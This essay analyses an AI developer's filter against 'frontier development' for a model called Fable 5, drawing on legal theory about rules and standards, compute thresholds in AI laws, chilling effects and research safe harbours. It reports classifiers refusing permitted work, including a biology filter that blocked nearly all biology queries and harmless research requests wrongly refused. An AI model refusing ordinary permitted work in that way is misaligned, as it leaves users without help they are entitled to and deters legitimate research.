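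Diver expected prohibitions to be more transparent than the criteria for granting licences. Ordinary people have to follow a prohibition on their own, while a few officials can weigh the often complicated facts of a licence application at length. Anthropic acted much like a licensing agency when it chose the partners who could use Mythos 5, so it had good reason to weigh many factors there, but its filter on Fable 5 was a prohibition for everyone else.

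None of this supports a general preference for rules or for standards. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precise agency rules. Diver, who based part of his article on a report he wrote for the Conference, nevertheless called generalizations about the best degree of precision "inherently suspect".

Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, doubted that anyone could settle the debate in general, because each side can redescribe the other's virtues as vices, calling certainty rigidity and flexibility arbitrariness. The US Supreme Court has taken both positions. In 1927 Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who could not see whether a train was coming had to stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934 Justice Cardozo pointed out that a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the truck,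 and the Court returned to a standard of reasonable caution. Much later, in *Formalism and Realism in Ruins*, Schlag described the dispute as a local version of a wider conflict in American legal thought, in which neither side can deliver what it promises. That is a good reply to anyone who defends rules in general, but a developer can still compare two drafts of the same clause.

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2010) argued that an opaque standard can be useful because it makes people deliberate about what they should do. Her argument makes some sense for a researcher who has to consider whether a project could help someone build a dangerous system. But it is a poor defence of the word "compete", because a customer who thinks hard about that word is mostly working out Anthropic's commercial interests.

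### Can a classifier replace both?

A classifier has to either block or allow each borderline request. It typically scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold set by the developer. With a threshold of 0.80, a request that scores 0.79 gets an answer and one that scores 0.81 does not, even if the published policy is only three words long. To train the classifier, the developer usually needs a large set of example requests, each labeled with the correct decision, so someone has to decide many of the borderline cases that the published wording leaves open.

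Casey and Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that such technology would eventually make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a general goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands for every situation, which Casey and Niblett called micro-directives. A driver might see a limit of 43 miles per hour on the dashboard on a wet evening and 61 on a dry, empty road. The command would be as clear as a rule and would fit the circumstances as well as a standard.

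A filter on an AI model already does part of this, since it responds to the details of each request and gives an immediate answer. But engineers can measure how well the driver's machine meets its goal by counting crashes, and they have no comparable way to count unfair competition or dangerous acceleration in AI research. Better prediction also won't settle whether Anthropic should block a commercial rival with excellent safeguards. Somebody at the company has to decide that first, and Casey and Niblett's machines can then apply the decision with little effort.

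The driver also sees the limit before choosing a speed, whereas an AI customer can read the developer's policy but not the classifier. By Kaplow's timing test, the classifier counts as a rule because the developer fixes its calculation and threshold before a request arrives. But part of his case for rules was that people can easily work out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, and customers can't do that with a calculation they never see.

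This matters little for a single request, because the engineer can send it and find out in seconds, but it matters much more for a project. A start-up that plans to spend nine months writing kernels for a new chip can try a dozen sample requests today, but it can't be sure how the thousands it sends later will be handled. The developer could lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 in the meantime without changing its written policy. Two engineers with the same problem may also get different results because they phrase it differently. Customers therefore still have to plan around a standard, even though the developer gets most of the benefits of a rule, including fast, inexpensive decisions.

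Diver tolerated some unpublished instructions because agency staff share the same training and work under supervision. Their internal rules, which are mostly about which cases to pursue, can therefore be looser than the rules for the public. He made an exception for inspection policies because they determine what a business has to show inspectors, as well as what inspectors examine, and inspectors work too far from the office to be closely supervised. The instructions behind a classifier are much closer to an inspection policy. They determine what customers can get from the model, and no supervisor can check more than a small share of the decisions.

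Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* concludes that more computing power favours standards, which is nearly the opposite of Casey and Niblett's conclusion. As software gets better at finding and predicting legal decisions, people can foresee more accurately how a court will apply a standard, so the standard's main disadvantage shrinks. This is plausible for a standard like reasonable care, on which courts have published thousands of decisions. But it does little for an AI developer's customers at present, because without public rulings on competitor clauses or a public record of refusals, the software would have almost no data to learn from.

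### Moving from principles to rules

Governments that regulate AI developers face the same choice. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to test models by a particular procedure. They ask how specific each requirement should be allowed to get, and who should specify it. For instance, a regulator can set the principle and let developers fill in the details. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including evaluating models, protecting model weights and preventing misuse.

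Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build their own expertise. They expect regulation to become more rule-based over time. They argue for starting with principles on the assumption that people understand the risks poorly, many safety practices are still immature, and developers are in the best position to improve them. The case for rules therefore gets stronger as regulators learn which practices work and hire the staff to keep detailed requirements up to date. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, takes a broadly similar approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which leaves much of the detail to them.

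A developer as unsure about the dangers of acceleration as Anthropic was will struggle to list in its restrictions the kinds of help that matter most. It may be better to publish a modest standard and learn from the cases that arise than to announce a detailed rule that turns out to be mistaken.

A government leaves details to AI developers because they understand the technology better than its officials do. This reason for using a broad standard mostly doesn't apply when Anthropic restricts its customers, because Anthropic both writes the rule and knows best what Claude can do. Customers know more about their own projects, but Anthropic can't let each of them decide what counts as competing, since a rival would exempt itself.

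Private firms can also change a rule more easily than governments can. A legislature may need years to amend a statute, and Diver observed that bodies with many members tend to choose open-ended wording because it is easier to agree on. A developer has a single management, which can normally change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice and a support page in an afternoon. Frequent changes cause problems for customers who plan ahead, but the risk of being stuck with an obsolete rule is a much weaker reason for a company to avoid precise rules than it is for a legislature.

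Supervision is the hardest part of the proposal for Anthropic to copy. A regulator that relies on principles has to discuss them with the firms it regulates, which is possible because only a few companies build frontier models. Unlike a regulator, Anthropic competes with these companies, and it can't hold such discussions with every API customer. But if the safeguard affects as few organizations as Anthropic first estimated, the company could explain to most of them how it interprets the category, and publish the answers it gives repeatedly as rules.

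## Can "frontier development" be defined?

A developer that wants to replace a standard with a rule has to define "frontier development" by conditions that people can check, and both words make this difficult. The frontier moves whenever a better model comes out. "Development" covers jobs such as cleaning data, splitting work across several chips and diagnosing failed training runs, which engineers do at many ordinary software firms as well as at the leading laboratories.

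One such firm belongs to Jonathon Ready, who wrote the post about Fable 5 that Willison quoted in June. Ready runs Wanderfugl, a small travel app without outside investors, and trained an embedding model and a reranker for it. The reranker moves the best matches in a rough list of search results to the top. Ready also fine-tunes models like CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with written descriptions. Ready points out that CLIP was a frontier research project five years ago and that a travel start-up can now adapt it.

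Wanderfugl is clearly not a frontier laboratory, and CLIP isn't an LLM, but individual questions are harder to classify. If the training of a hotel-ranking model stalls, Ready might ask Claude why the loss (the measure of the model's errors) has stopped falling. An engineer at one of Anthropic's rivals might ask the same thing in nearly the same words. Techniques also spread from leading laboratories to ordinary firms, as CLIP's history shows, so a list of frontier techniques will eventually describe routine work unless someone removes outdated entries.

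A drafter also has to decide whether the definition of "frontier" should change as models improve. A definition meant to limit competition should follow the best models, because a copy of a three-year-old model wins few customers. A fixed level of ability makes more sense if the worry is danger, since a model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Anthropic gave both reasons for its category, and its wording fits either.

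### How laws define the frontier

Legislators have had to settle the same question. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, examined their attempts in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. It concluded that a law that regulated frontier models without defining them would be "unacceptably uncertain" in scope, leading some companies to do more than the law required and others to break it by accident.

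Its example of a similar dispute is about electric motors. A US energy law regulated "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors of between a quarter and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won, largely because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency now needs clearer permission from Congress to define "frontier" numerically.

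Most AI laws use a number from the start, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. Engineers call this training compute and count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps such as one multiplication. For a typical language model it is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. A university model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁰, which one such chip would finish in three and a half days.

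The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change this threshold, and can also designate a model below it using seven criteria, including benchmark results and number of users. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, favours a definition that changes with capabilities in this way, because a fixed threshold can put two equally capable models under different rules.

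Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. A start-up that fine-tunes a large model for a week therefore falls far below the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less clear on this point. It covers foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) above 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning. Read literally, the law might treat an app maker as a frontier developer if it briefly fine-tunes a free model that was already above the threshold. The legislature surely did not intend this, and a court would probably avoid the result, but the European one-third rule prevents the argument altogether.

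SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition, so that "frontier model" applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (provision as reproduced by Counsel Stack). This is circular. Companies can use the number to see what the law covers today, but officials who want to revise it have only the undefined word "frontier" to guide them. They also can't make the change themselves. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that lawmakers had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

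New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This closed a gap, because distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability with a small fraction of the original compute. New York later moved its law closer to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois as the third state with such a law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the states' definitions. But that draft added a revenue threshold for frontier developers, which would have excluded a laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue.

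The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan, corrected this. Any company that trains a model past the compute threshold is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and two higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending. The intended threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), but the bill's text prints it as "10✖26", which equals 260 and would cover every language model.

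| Law or bill | Which models it covers | Which companies have further duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | no separate test |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from one for more than $5 million | developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for such models; academic research at universities is exempt |
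| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 | foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years; more duties above $5 billion and from $10 billion |

The July bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a company build an equally dangerous model with less compute. The department could therefore exempt harmless models but could not extend the law to dangerous models that use less compute than the threshold.

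Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two newer proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system for advanced models. Targeted News Service dates the bill's introduction to 3 December. The definition matters even more in a licensing law than in a reporting law, because a company with a borderline model has to know before release whether it needs approval.

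The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would regulate development as well as finished models. A federal body could enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a threshold. If "inputs" included help from another company's model, the act would regulate much the same activity as Anthropic's filter, but by supervising the laboratory that receives the help.

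The Trump administration already runs a system for checking top models before release, but it hasn't published the rules. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is not known which models the system covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared US and international approaches and found that they mostly agree on what developers should do, but differ on whom they cover and how large a model has to be to be covered.

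### What a compute threshold leaves out

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out two advantages of a compute threshold. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterward. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can stop serving its purpose.

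In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercial machines improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to keep raising the threshold to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

The AI thresholds may also come to cover a large part of the industry. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks made a similar complaint about a draft bill from Anthropic, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces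 his post and gives the draft's threshold as 10²⁵. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized the same draft as too weak. If the reported figure is right, Anthropic proposed a numerical threshold for the frontier in law, while its own filter had none.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, changed its definition of a covered model between drafts. Besides models above a compute threshold, the May 2024 version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with 10²⁶ operations. This would have caught later models that reached the same ability with less compute, so a legislature worried about danger would prefer it. The final version dropped the performance test and required the training to cost more than $100 million, so that cheap models would fall outside the definition as computing prices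 dropped. A legislature worried about burdening start-ups would prefer this version.

### From a finished model to a request for help

Under all these laws, a developer assesses its own model and has the records to do so. An AI company that receives a request for help has only the request, any attached files, and what it knows about the account.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix the code that saves a model's weights every thousand steps. The same code may run on eight chips or 8,000, and the number is in a settings file that the engineer has no reason to share. Even a request that mentions eight chips may belong to a huge project, because engineers normally test their code on a small run before starting a large one.

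The model in question often doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its capabilities until after training, and its total compute may depend on how well the early stages go. Legislators have partly solved this problem in rules that apply to developers. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the EU AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Both provisions depend on plans in the company's own files.

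Even a perfect description of the finished model wouldn't show which requests contributed to it. Developing a flagship model may involve a hundred thousand requests for AI help, from designing its training software to making slides for a planning meeting. A filter has to classify each of these requests separately, whereas a statute can classify the model as a whole.

A compute threshold misses research that isn't tied to a particular model. A scientist may find a way to train models with half the compute without training a large model, and every leading laboratory may use the method within months. This work may advance the frontier more than another large training run would.

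An over-inclusive initial filter also does limited harm if a closer look follows. LawAI's (2025) comments on California's policy recommended compute as an initial filter, complemented by capability tests. By contrast, when Anthropic's filter blocks a request, a less capable model may answer it, but nobody examines the project to see whether the block was right.

### Five ways to draw the line

A definition that applies to requests could still borrow from the laws, or describe the activity, the customer or the customer's aim. The sample definitions below are deliberately specific so that their errors are easy to find.

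| Test | Sample definition of frontier development | What a single request shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | work on a general-purpose model whose training will use more than 10²⁶ operations | rarely the size of the planned run |
| Measured capability | work on a model that will score within five points of the best public model on a named index | nothing reliable about an unfinished model |
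| Listed activities | building pretraining pipelines for language models, software for training across several chips, or chips for machine learning | usually the activity |
| Identity of the actor | any request from a corporate group that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | nothing, though the account may name the customer |
| Purpose | any activity intended to produce a model as capable as the best now available | only what the user chooses to mention |

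A test based on **training compute** would exempt nearly all university research, and a customer who knows a model's planned size could apply it quickly. It would miss distilled copies of frontier models, a gap New York's legislature tried to close. It would also miss chip design, because a chip isn't a model. As training gets cheaper, the test would cover more companies that are far from the frontier.

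**Measured capability.** A capability test is closer to what a developer cares about, but it makes a customer's classification depend on other developers' releases. Suppose a rival expects its next model to score 160 when the best public model scores 164, and the project counts as frontier development. If Anthropic then releases a model that scores 172, the project no longer counts, even though the rival has changed nothing. In a post on relative definitions, LawAI draws a comparison with generic drugs, whose makers get a lighter review by showing that a drug is similar to an approved one. But a customer asking for help with training code, unlike a drug maker, has no finished product to compare.

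The choice of index also matters, because a model that specializes in writing training code could score poorly on a general index and still greatly speed up AI research. A bill introduced in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) instead describes evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without anyone prompting it to. This wording captures what Anthropic fears better than a benchmark score does, but someone would still have to judge what counts as "materially", which a numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

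**Listed activities.** The sample list copies Anthropic's three original examples, and it is the only one of the five tests that a filter can usually apply to the words of a request. Like Anthropic's wording, it sets no minimum size, so it covers a student's toy model. A minimum would exclude that model, but the filter would again need a number that the request doesn't contain. The list also arguably omits the design of exercises for a model's later training, which can matter a great deal to a flagship model.

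**Identity of the actor.** A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argued that governments should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of particular models or uses. US law already does this with banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. The argument is strong for a regulator, which can inspect a whole company but can't keep up with every model, and weaker for a request filter. A test based on a company's spending would cover an Alphabet team working on hospital software, because Alphabet also owns Google. It would miss a new laboratory with brilliant staff that had spent only $200 million so far.

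Anthropic already turns away some companies because of who owns them, so checks on identity aren't new to it. But defining frontier development by a list of the biggest spenders on AI would be hard to defend as a safety measure, because those companies are more or less Anthropic's main rivals. The definition would at least have the advantage of candour, since every company would know whether the restriction applied to it.

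**Purpose.** Dean Ball, who attacked Anthropic's hidden safeguard in June, has drafted a model statute that defines frontier AI research and development as "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced models on extensive, diverse data. A test of intent distinguishes projects whose code looks identical, such as a hotel-ranking model and a rival to Claude. But the definition depends on the word "advanced", so a purpose test still needs one of the other tests to specify what the person intends to build.

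A purpose test would also cover a founder who hopes to overtake OpenAI but has only one chip and a weekend to work with, and so threatens nobody. It would leave out a researcher who only wants to publish a faster training method, even if every laboratory adopts it. A court can infer purpose from budgets, emails and job advertisements, but a filter depends on what the user says, and a user who wants to get past it will leave the purpose out.

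### Six projects under five definitions

The next table applies the sample definitions to six projects. The travel company is Ready's, and the other five are invented. A "yes" means the project, with all its facts known, would count as frontier development.

| Project | Compute | Capability | Activities | Actor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company that trains its own embedding model and reranker | no | no | unclear | no | no |
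| University group that pretrains a language model with one billion parameters on four chips | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Safety researcher who trains 200 tiny language models on eight chips to see when certain behaviours appear | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Chip start-up that designs an AI accelerator and trains no models | no | no | yes | no | unclear |
| Non-profit that pretrains an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, hoping to match the best | no | unclear | yes | no | yes |
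| Leading laboratory that wants a script to remove duplicate rows from its sales records | no | no | no | yes | no |

The travel company is marked "unclear" because of the words "language models". An embedding model that reads hotel descriptions is arguably a small language model, and if Ready trained it from scratch, the software it used was arguably a pretraining pipeline. A drafter could fix this by specifying models that generate text, but the list would still include the university group and the safety researcher, who studies what happens during training.

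The compute column contains no "yes". That seems right for the university and the safety researcher, whose models are far too small to cause concern. The non-profit is a harder case. By the formula above, its model needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold, but any company in the world could use the finished weights, including companies with poor safeguards. A developer worried about acceleration might care more about this project than about another closed model from a large company.

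The start-up's accelerator could also matter more than any single training run if leading laboratories bought it in large numbers. Only the list of activities clearly includes it. Under the purpose test, the founders could truthfully say that they intend to sell chips and that buyers decide what to train, though this would not remove all concern.

The actor test is most clearly wrong when it counts the laboratory's work on its sales records as frontier development, since tidying a sales table doesn't advance the frontier. But if an engineer at the laboratory runs the same script on web pages that will go into its next flagship model, the script becomes part of a pretraining pipeline. The answers under the compute, capability, activities and purpose tests could then all change to "yes", even though the code is the same.

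The purpose test comes closest to sorting the six projects as a developer worried about acceleration would want. It leaves out the travel company, the university, the safety researcher and the sales table, and it includes the non-profit. It is also the easiest test to evade, because users can simply not state their purpose. The list of activities needs the least background information but makes the most mistakes about small projects. The university, the safety researcher or the non-profit could each ask why training barely speeds up on four chips instead of one, and a filter with no other information has to treat them all alike.

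Customers are in a much better position, because they know what they are building. If a developer published its list of activities with a minimum of, say, 10²⁵ operations, the university group could multiply three numbers and see that its model fell below the minimum by a factor of more than 80,000. The filter might still block one of its requests by mistake, but the group would know before it started that its project was allowed, and could cite the minimum when it complained.

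## Do unclear restrictions deter permitted research?

Anthropic has published no such minimum, so a university group that wants Claude's help with a small language model has to guess whether the terms allow it. The group may go ahead, use a weaker tool, or drop the project. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up permitted conduct for fear that someone will treat it as forbidden. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, explains that in US free-speech law a challenger to a vague law need not show that anyone has stayed silent. But a developer deciding how much to spend on clearer wording needs at least a rough idea of how often people hold back.

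### Why people hold back

Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gave the account of chilling effects that most lawyers still use. A vague law worries people who can't tell whether it covers them. Even people who are sure their conduct is lawful have some reason to avoid it, because a court may get the case wrong and a defence costs money. Schauer distinguished chilling from ordinary deterrence. A ban on copying Claude's answers works as intended when a rival decides not to copy them, but it has a chilling effect when a student gives up on a harmless cell-counting program for fear of the ban.

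Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permitted project is worth 100 to a researcher. The researcher would lose 600 if the developer judged the project a breach and closed the account, and thinks there is a 20% chance of that. The expected loss is 0.2 × 600 = 120, which is more than the project is worth, so the researcher drops it. Losing the account can outweigh the project's value several times over because the researcher probably uses the same account for other work.

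At these values, the researcher would drop the project if the perceived risk were above about 17%. A definition that lowered the perceived risk to 5% would cut the expected loss to 30, and the researcher would go ahead even though the developer permitted nothing new. The researcher also counts only private gains, and so leaves out the additional 300 that the published results might be worth to other people.

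The same calculation can also lead to too little caution. Suppose a rival's project is clearly prohibited, and the rival also stands to gain 100 from it and lose 600 if caught. If the developer has only a 10% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 60, which is less than the gain, so the rival goes ahead. The same clause can therefore deter an honest researcher without deterring the competitor it was written for.

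Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each of these effects wins. In their model, a person chooses how far to take some activity, such as running trains whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Call the level of risk *x*. The person gains *B*(*x*), and other people bear costs of *L*(*x*). Nobody knows in advance where a court will set the legal limit, so *F*(*x*) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below *x*, in which case the person pays the full *L*(*x*). The expected payoff is

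*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

The best level for society is *x*\*, where a small further step adds as much benefit as cost. At that point, a further step changes the person's own payoff at the rate

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*),

where *L*′ is the extra harm from the step and *F*′ is the extra chance of having to pay. The first term tempts people to go too far, because they may escape paying for the extra harm. The second term holds them back, because each step makes it likelier that they will pay for everything. If the second term is larger, people are too cautious. This can happen even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict, and people who dislike risk will be more cautious still.

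Whether uncertainty makes people too cautious depends heavily on how the penalty starts. If people pay only for the harm they cause beyond the legal limit, uncertainty makes them too bold. They become too cautious when the penalty jumps as soon as they cross the limit. Closing an account is that kind of penalty, since a customer slightly over the limit loses as much as one far over it.

Suppose a start-up believes the developer would object to its language model above some size, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 10 billion parameters. Each extra billion parameters then adds ten percentage points to the risk of an objection. If losing access would cost the start-up 600, each extra billion has an expected cost of 60, and the start-up will stop growing its model once another billion is worth less than that. If the developer's first response were instead a warning that cost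 the start-up 50, the expected cost of each extra billion would be only 5. A developer can therefore reduce the deterrent to permitted research without improving its definition, though a mild first penalty also does less to discourage real breaches.

Few people calculate like this. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) criticized Schauer's theory as too narrow and poorly supported by evidence, and argued that people unsure what a rule requires mostly conform to what they think others expect. On this view, a chilling effect encourages conformity as well as deterring people from acting. A doctoral student who has never read the terms may avoid asking Claude about pretraining because nobody else in the laboratory does.

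### Evidence of chilling

Abandoned projects leave few records, and Penney noted that studies of deterrence are scarce, especially on how companies' practices affect behaviour. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney recalls realizing that Edward Snowden's June 2013 leaks about US online surveillance had created a real-world experiment, so a laboratory one was unnecessary. Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the leaks. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, although reading the articles was legal throughout.

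This is decent evidence that people avoid lawful activity when they feel watched, but we can infer little from it about the size of the effect from a competitor clause. That effect could be smaller, because newspapers around the world covered the leaks, whereas many customers never read a developer's terms. The government doing the watching could also prosecute people, which a developer can't do. But a company that has built its main product on Claude might be deterred more, since it risks much more than a Wikipedia reader did.

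A developer could run a similar study on its own records by publishing a clearer definition and then checking whether customers asked for more help with model training that was already permitted. Outsiders would have to survey researchers, including those who had given up on a project.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the best-known account of AI researchers' fears, leaves those people out. It draws on informal discussions among its authors and other people who test AI models for flaws. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarized pictures, without giving a warning or a reason. Suspensions without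 refunds could quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

The behaviour that Longpre and colleagues describe fits Penney's theory at least as well as Schauer's. Many researchers waited to see what others did, then copied it. Others had an incentive to choose milder problems, such as harmful text instead of more provocative images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers who were deterred altogether, so it can't show how common such deterrence is.

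Their evidence also covers restrictions that may be clear. Someone who tests whether a model will write hate speech, for example, often has to break a rule against generating it. Some of the deterrence therefore comes from bans that are too broad, which better definitions wouldn't fix. The university group's project, by contrast, is probably permitted, but the group can't be sure.

### Protection for researchers

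Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, which usually require them to keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals afterward. Longpre and colleagues particularly objected to letting the company alone decide who was acting in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved in their policies for security research.

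OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its own safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though it left the scope somewhat ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith testing of AI systems. CyberScoop reported that the framework builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers still need to check what each developer has promised.

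All of these arrangements protect people who examine a developer's model. They would not help a safety researcher who asks Claude to debug the training code for 200 tiny language models, because that researcher is using Claude as a tool. One promise in the 2024 proposal is more relevant to competitor clauses, because developers would agree not to limit research on the grounds that "it may be against the interests of our company". But it too covers only research into the developer's own systems.

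### Permitted work that a filter blocks

A developer that reviews its logs can count the permitted requests it refused, but not the researchers who never sent a request because the wording was unclear. The two problems also need different remedies. Clearer terms won't stop a classifier from misreading training code. A nearly perfect classifier would refuse few permitted requests, but it wouldn't reassure customers who can't see how it works and worry about their accounts.

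One problem can still make the other worse. An engineer who gets a "frontier_llm" refusal learns that Anthropic thinks the request could help a competitor. If a single mistaken refusal raises the engineer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, the expected loss in the earlier example rises from 30 to 120, which is enough to end the project.

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if prohibited requests are rare. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are prohibited and the filter catches 90.

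| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 210 | 999,690 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly allows more than 99.97% of permitted requests, yet 210 of the 300 requests it flags, or 70%, are permitted. The 300 flags match Anthropic's first estimate of 0.03% of traffic, which Willison quoted, but we can't tell from that percentage how many flags are mistakes. If 250 requests were prohibited and the classifier caught 225 of them, only 75 of the 300 flags, or 25%, would be mistakes.

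This matters for Anthropic's decision to charge for "frontier_llm" refusals, which it justified partly by saying that it flags few requests by mistake. In the example, the 210 mistakes are a small share of a million requests, but they make up 70% of refusals, which is more relevant to a customer whose request has just been refused.

### What users have complained about

Some of the best-known complaints about Fable 5 seem to be about its biology filter, so they are not evidence about the frontier filter. Understanding AI's question about protein almost certainly set off the biology filter, and Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterward. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quoted a joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reported that some users' sessions had stopped during harmless tasks.

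According to Understanding AI, critics in June feared that Anthropic's restrictions would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable 5 or doing AI research in the public interest. Making the switch to another model visible solved part of the benchmarking problem, because testers could mark the answers that came from the other model. But they still couldn't measure how Fable 5 would have answered those questions.

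One critic reported that friends in safety research couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. That is second-hand evidence of uncertainty, not of blocked research. Another reader gave a first-hand account of having corrections to a machine learning preprint switched to Opus 4.8, but the comment doesn't establish which classifier was responsible. This one plausible case of wrongly blocked AI research is much too little to estimate an error rate, which Anthropic is in a far better position to do.

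### How Anthropic narrowed its biology filter

Anthropic has published more about its mistakes in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a safety margin, it also blocked requests that resembled dangerous ones but were very likely harmless.

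Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful purposes. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

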